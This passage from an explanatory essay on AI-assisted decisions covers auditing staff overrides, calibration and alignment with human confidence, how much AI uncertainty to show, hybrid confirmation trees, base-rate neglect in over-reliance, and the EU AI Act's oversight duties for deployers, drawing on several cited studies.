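Suppose the tool recommended visits for 200 patients whose predicted risk averaged 15%, and nurses decided against all 200 visits. If the predictions were right, about 30 of these patients should return. If only 16 (8%) return, the nurses probably had information the tool lacked, and their decisions were good because the rate is below the 10% threshold for a visit. If 24 (12%) return, the nurses may still have recognised patients with lower risk than predicted, but overriding the tool was a mistake because the rate is above the threshold.

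This calculation works only if the tool's 15% is accurate for patients who get no visit. It also covers only one direction, because when a nurse visits someone the tool placed at 4% and the patient stays well, nobody knows whether the visit is the reason.

In the mid-Atlantic city, even hundreds of cases per judge were too few to identify the best judges reliably. Auditors are therefore more likely to learn something from grouping overrides by the reason given, such as "confused on the phone", than from ranking staff. They should also compare overrides across groups of patients or defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of sentencing in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

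Auditors can't examine every decision. The crudest way to keep undetected errors below 5% is to check a random 95% of cases, which works even if the tool is always wrong but saves almost no work. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tests methods that use the AI's confidence to choose which cases to check while still keeping undetected errors within the limit. These methods assume that the auditor can establish the right answer.

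### When outcomes never arrive

For reports of child abuse and for missile warnings, deployers often have to test something other than outcomes.

Consistency checks still work, and they don't require knowing how the forecasts will turn out. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was three to four times as large as for next-day forecasts.

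Deployers can also test judgements on cases with known answers, as laboratories do when they mix DNA samples themselves and as Cooke's method does with experts. They can give two people the same files separately and see how often they agree. They can also ask about events that would come before the one in question and can be checked sooner, such as whether an army calls up its reserves this week. None of these checks shows that the final probability is right, since the known cases may be easier and two people may make the same mistake.

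### Calibrated numbers that still mislead

Even an accurate tool can lead a sensible user to the wrong decision. Suppose an AI gives 100 patients a 60% chance of a disease, and 60 of them have it, so it is perfectly calibrated. Their doctor is very worried about 50 of them, and less worried about the rest, because of a shadow on their scans that usually comes from a harmless scar. Only 20 of those 50 are ill, compared with 40 of the others.

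If treatment is worthwhile above a 50% probability, the doctor should treat the patients who worry her less. Nobody would do that without a record showing that the patients who worry her more are less likely to need it. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as her own confidence or the AI's rises cannot make the best decisions here, however carefully she reasons.

Human-aligned calibration requires that the true probability never fall when the person's confidence and the AI's both stay the same or rise. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this rule. In the example, it is 40 percentage points (80% − 40%).

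In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI was equally well calibrated for everyone, but one group saw misleading samples. These had too many black cards when red was more likely than the AI said, and too many red cards when red was less likely. That group's maximum alignment error was 20 points, compared with 6 and 10 in two other groups.

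Participants whose first guess was wrong switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups. However, the groups saw different samples, so some groups' mistakes may have been easier to correct.

Another group saw the same misleading samples with an adjusted AI. The researchers had used other players' results to correct the AI's number separately for different levels of human confidence. In the doctor's case, this would mean showing 40% for the patients who worry her most and 80% for the others. The adjustment cut the maximum error to 12 points but improved decisions by only about 2 percentage points. It also requires people to record their own estimates first. Because it needs enough known outcomes at each level of confidence, it suits a radiology department better than a foreign ministry.

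### How much of the AI's uncertainty to show

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals. Participants were right 36% of the time on their own, 52% with the AI's ranked suggestions, and 57% when they also saw the probability of each suggestion. Those who said they knew more about the subject were less confident when they saw the probabilities, which the researchers consider appropriate. These participants may have used the AI as a second opinion, while others treated it as the expert.

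Always accepting the AI's first suggestion would have scored 59%. Showing the probabilities helped, but the participants' own knowledge added nothing on average.

A second experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, had 150 loan specialists decide on applications. Some saw the AI's risk score as a probability, while others saw only whether it was above or below 50%. The second group was 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster. Cut-offs of 30% and 70% did not work as well.

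Showing people less information can improve their decisions if they would use the rest badly. The specialists knew nothing useful that the AI did not, so a display that made them follow the AI more closely improved their results. But a nurse who has just spoken to Anna needs to know whether "above the threshold" means 11% or 90%, because what she heard might outweigh 11% but not 90%. Hospitals should find out whether their staff know anything useful that the AI does not before deciding what to show them.

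### Letting the person and the AI judge separately

The radiologists who saw an AI's probability counted the same evidence twice and gained nothing on average. One alternative is to hide the AI's answer from the person. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI each make a yes-or-no decision independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing either answer.

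Suppose each person is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right (60%), or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one (35% × 75%, or about 26%). The total is about 86%, which is better than one person or the AI alone.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The tree did better in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

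The gain came from how people handled disagreement with the AI. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people who saw its advice adopted it 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time, and the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The tree was therefore about 10 points more accurate than showing people the advice when the AI was right, and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree would become the less accurate option once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%.

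The researchers in this study tested the tree by pairing decisions that people had already made without AI. No organisation ran it, so nobody felt the pressure of knowing that a colleague and a machine had disagreed. The method also helps less when people and the AI make the same mistakes, because they then confirm each other's errors. Calculations in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) show that if all their decisions are highly correlated, the tree cannot beat both the AI and a vote of three people.

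It also produces a decision rather than a probability. If the AI recommends a visit at 10% risk and the nurse at 20%, they will disagree about a patient whose risk they both put at 15%, and a second nurse who settles the disagreement will be making a value judgement.

### Over-reliance as a neglected prior

Some users do the opposite of the radiologists and accept whatever the AI outputs. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues attribute this to base-rate neglect, the mistake clinicians made when they took a positive test for a rare disease as near-certain proof that the patient had it.

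Suppose an AI flags 80% of fraudulent insurance claims and 10% of honest ones, and 2% of claims are fraudulent. By Bayes' rule, a flagged claim has a 14% chance of being fraudulent. A user who mistakes the 80% detection rate for this chance ignores how rare fraud is.

In a follow-up, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from an experiment on forensic decisions. They conclude that people may make this error in some cases and not others, rather than having a stable tendency towards it. If so, deployers may find no staff who consistently trust the AI too much, and would do better to look for the kinds of case in which people stop thinking about the prior.

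They also argue that a more accurate AI could make over-reliance worse. In the insurance example, suppose an update raises the share of fraud the AI detects from 80% to 95% but leaves the false alarm rate unchanged. The correct probability for a flagged claim rises from 14% to 16%, while the careless user's figure rises from 80% to 95%. The argument depends on which kind of accuracy improves. If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1% instead, the correct probability would rise to 62% and the user's mistake would shrink.

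Their proposed remedy is a screen that first asks for the user's own estimate, then shows the AI's prediction and error rates, and finally calculates the combined probability. A slider shows how the result changes with the starting estimate. They have not tested the design. If the user bases her estimate on the same evidence as the AI, the calculation counts that evidence twice, and the result appears more authoritative than her own arithmetic would. The screen should therefore ask for her estimate before she examines anything the AI will also examine.

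### What the safeguards cost

Testing a language model on Potash's 1,590 questions cost between $1 and $70. People's time is the larger expense. The confirmation tree requires a full human judgement on every case and a second one in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. That is 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a three-person vote requires, but an officer with only minutes to assess an alarm may have nobody else to ask.

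Safeguards can also remove some of the benefit of a good tool. If the AI is right 95% of the time and each person 70%, the confirmation tree is right only 89% of the time, even if their errors are independent. An organisation might accept the extra mistakes because it wants a person to be answerable for each decision, but it should know that it is making this trade-off.

The worst outcome is to pay a reviewer who approves everything, because managers may believe that someone is catching the errors. A low override rate does not prove that a reviewer is missing errors, since the tool may be right. A better test is to add a few practice cases with known errors to the queue. A reviewer who notices half of such errors would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time. The database fault in Allegheny County amounted to a similar test.

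### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for uses it classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring. Article 14 mainly binds the companies that supply the systems. Suppliers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remember that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

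Article 26 covers deployers. They must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- suspend the system and notify the supplier and the authorities if it appears to pose a serious risk;
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months;
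- tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

These duties were set to apply to most listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

A deployer could meet these duties and still not know whether its staff improve the tool's decisions. Neither article requires an override audit or a comparison with the base rate. Six months of logs would also be too short for an outcome that can take two years to occur, such as a child's removal from home. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover missile warnings or intelligence estimates.
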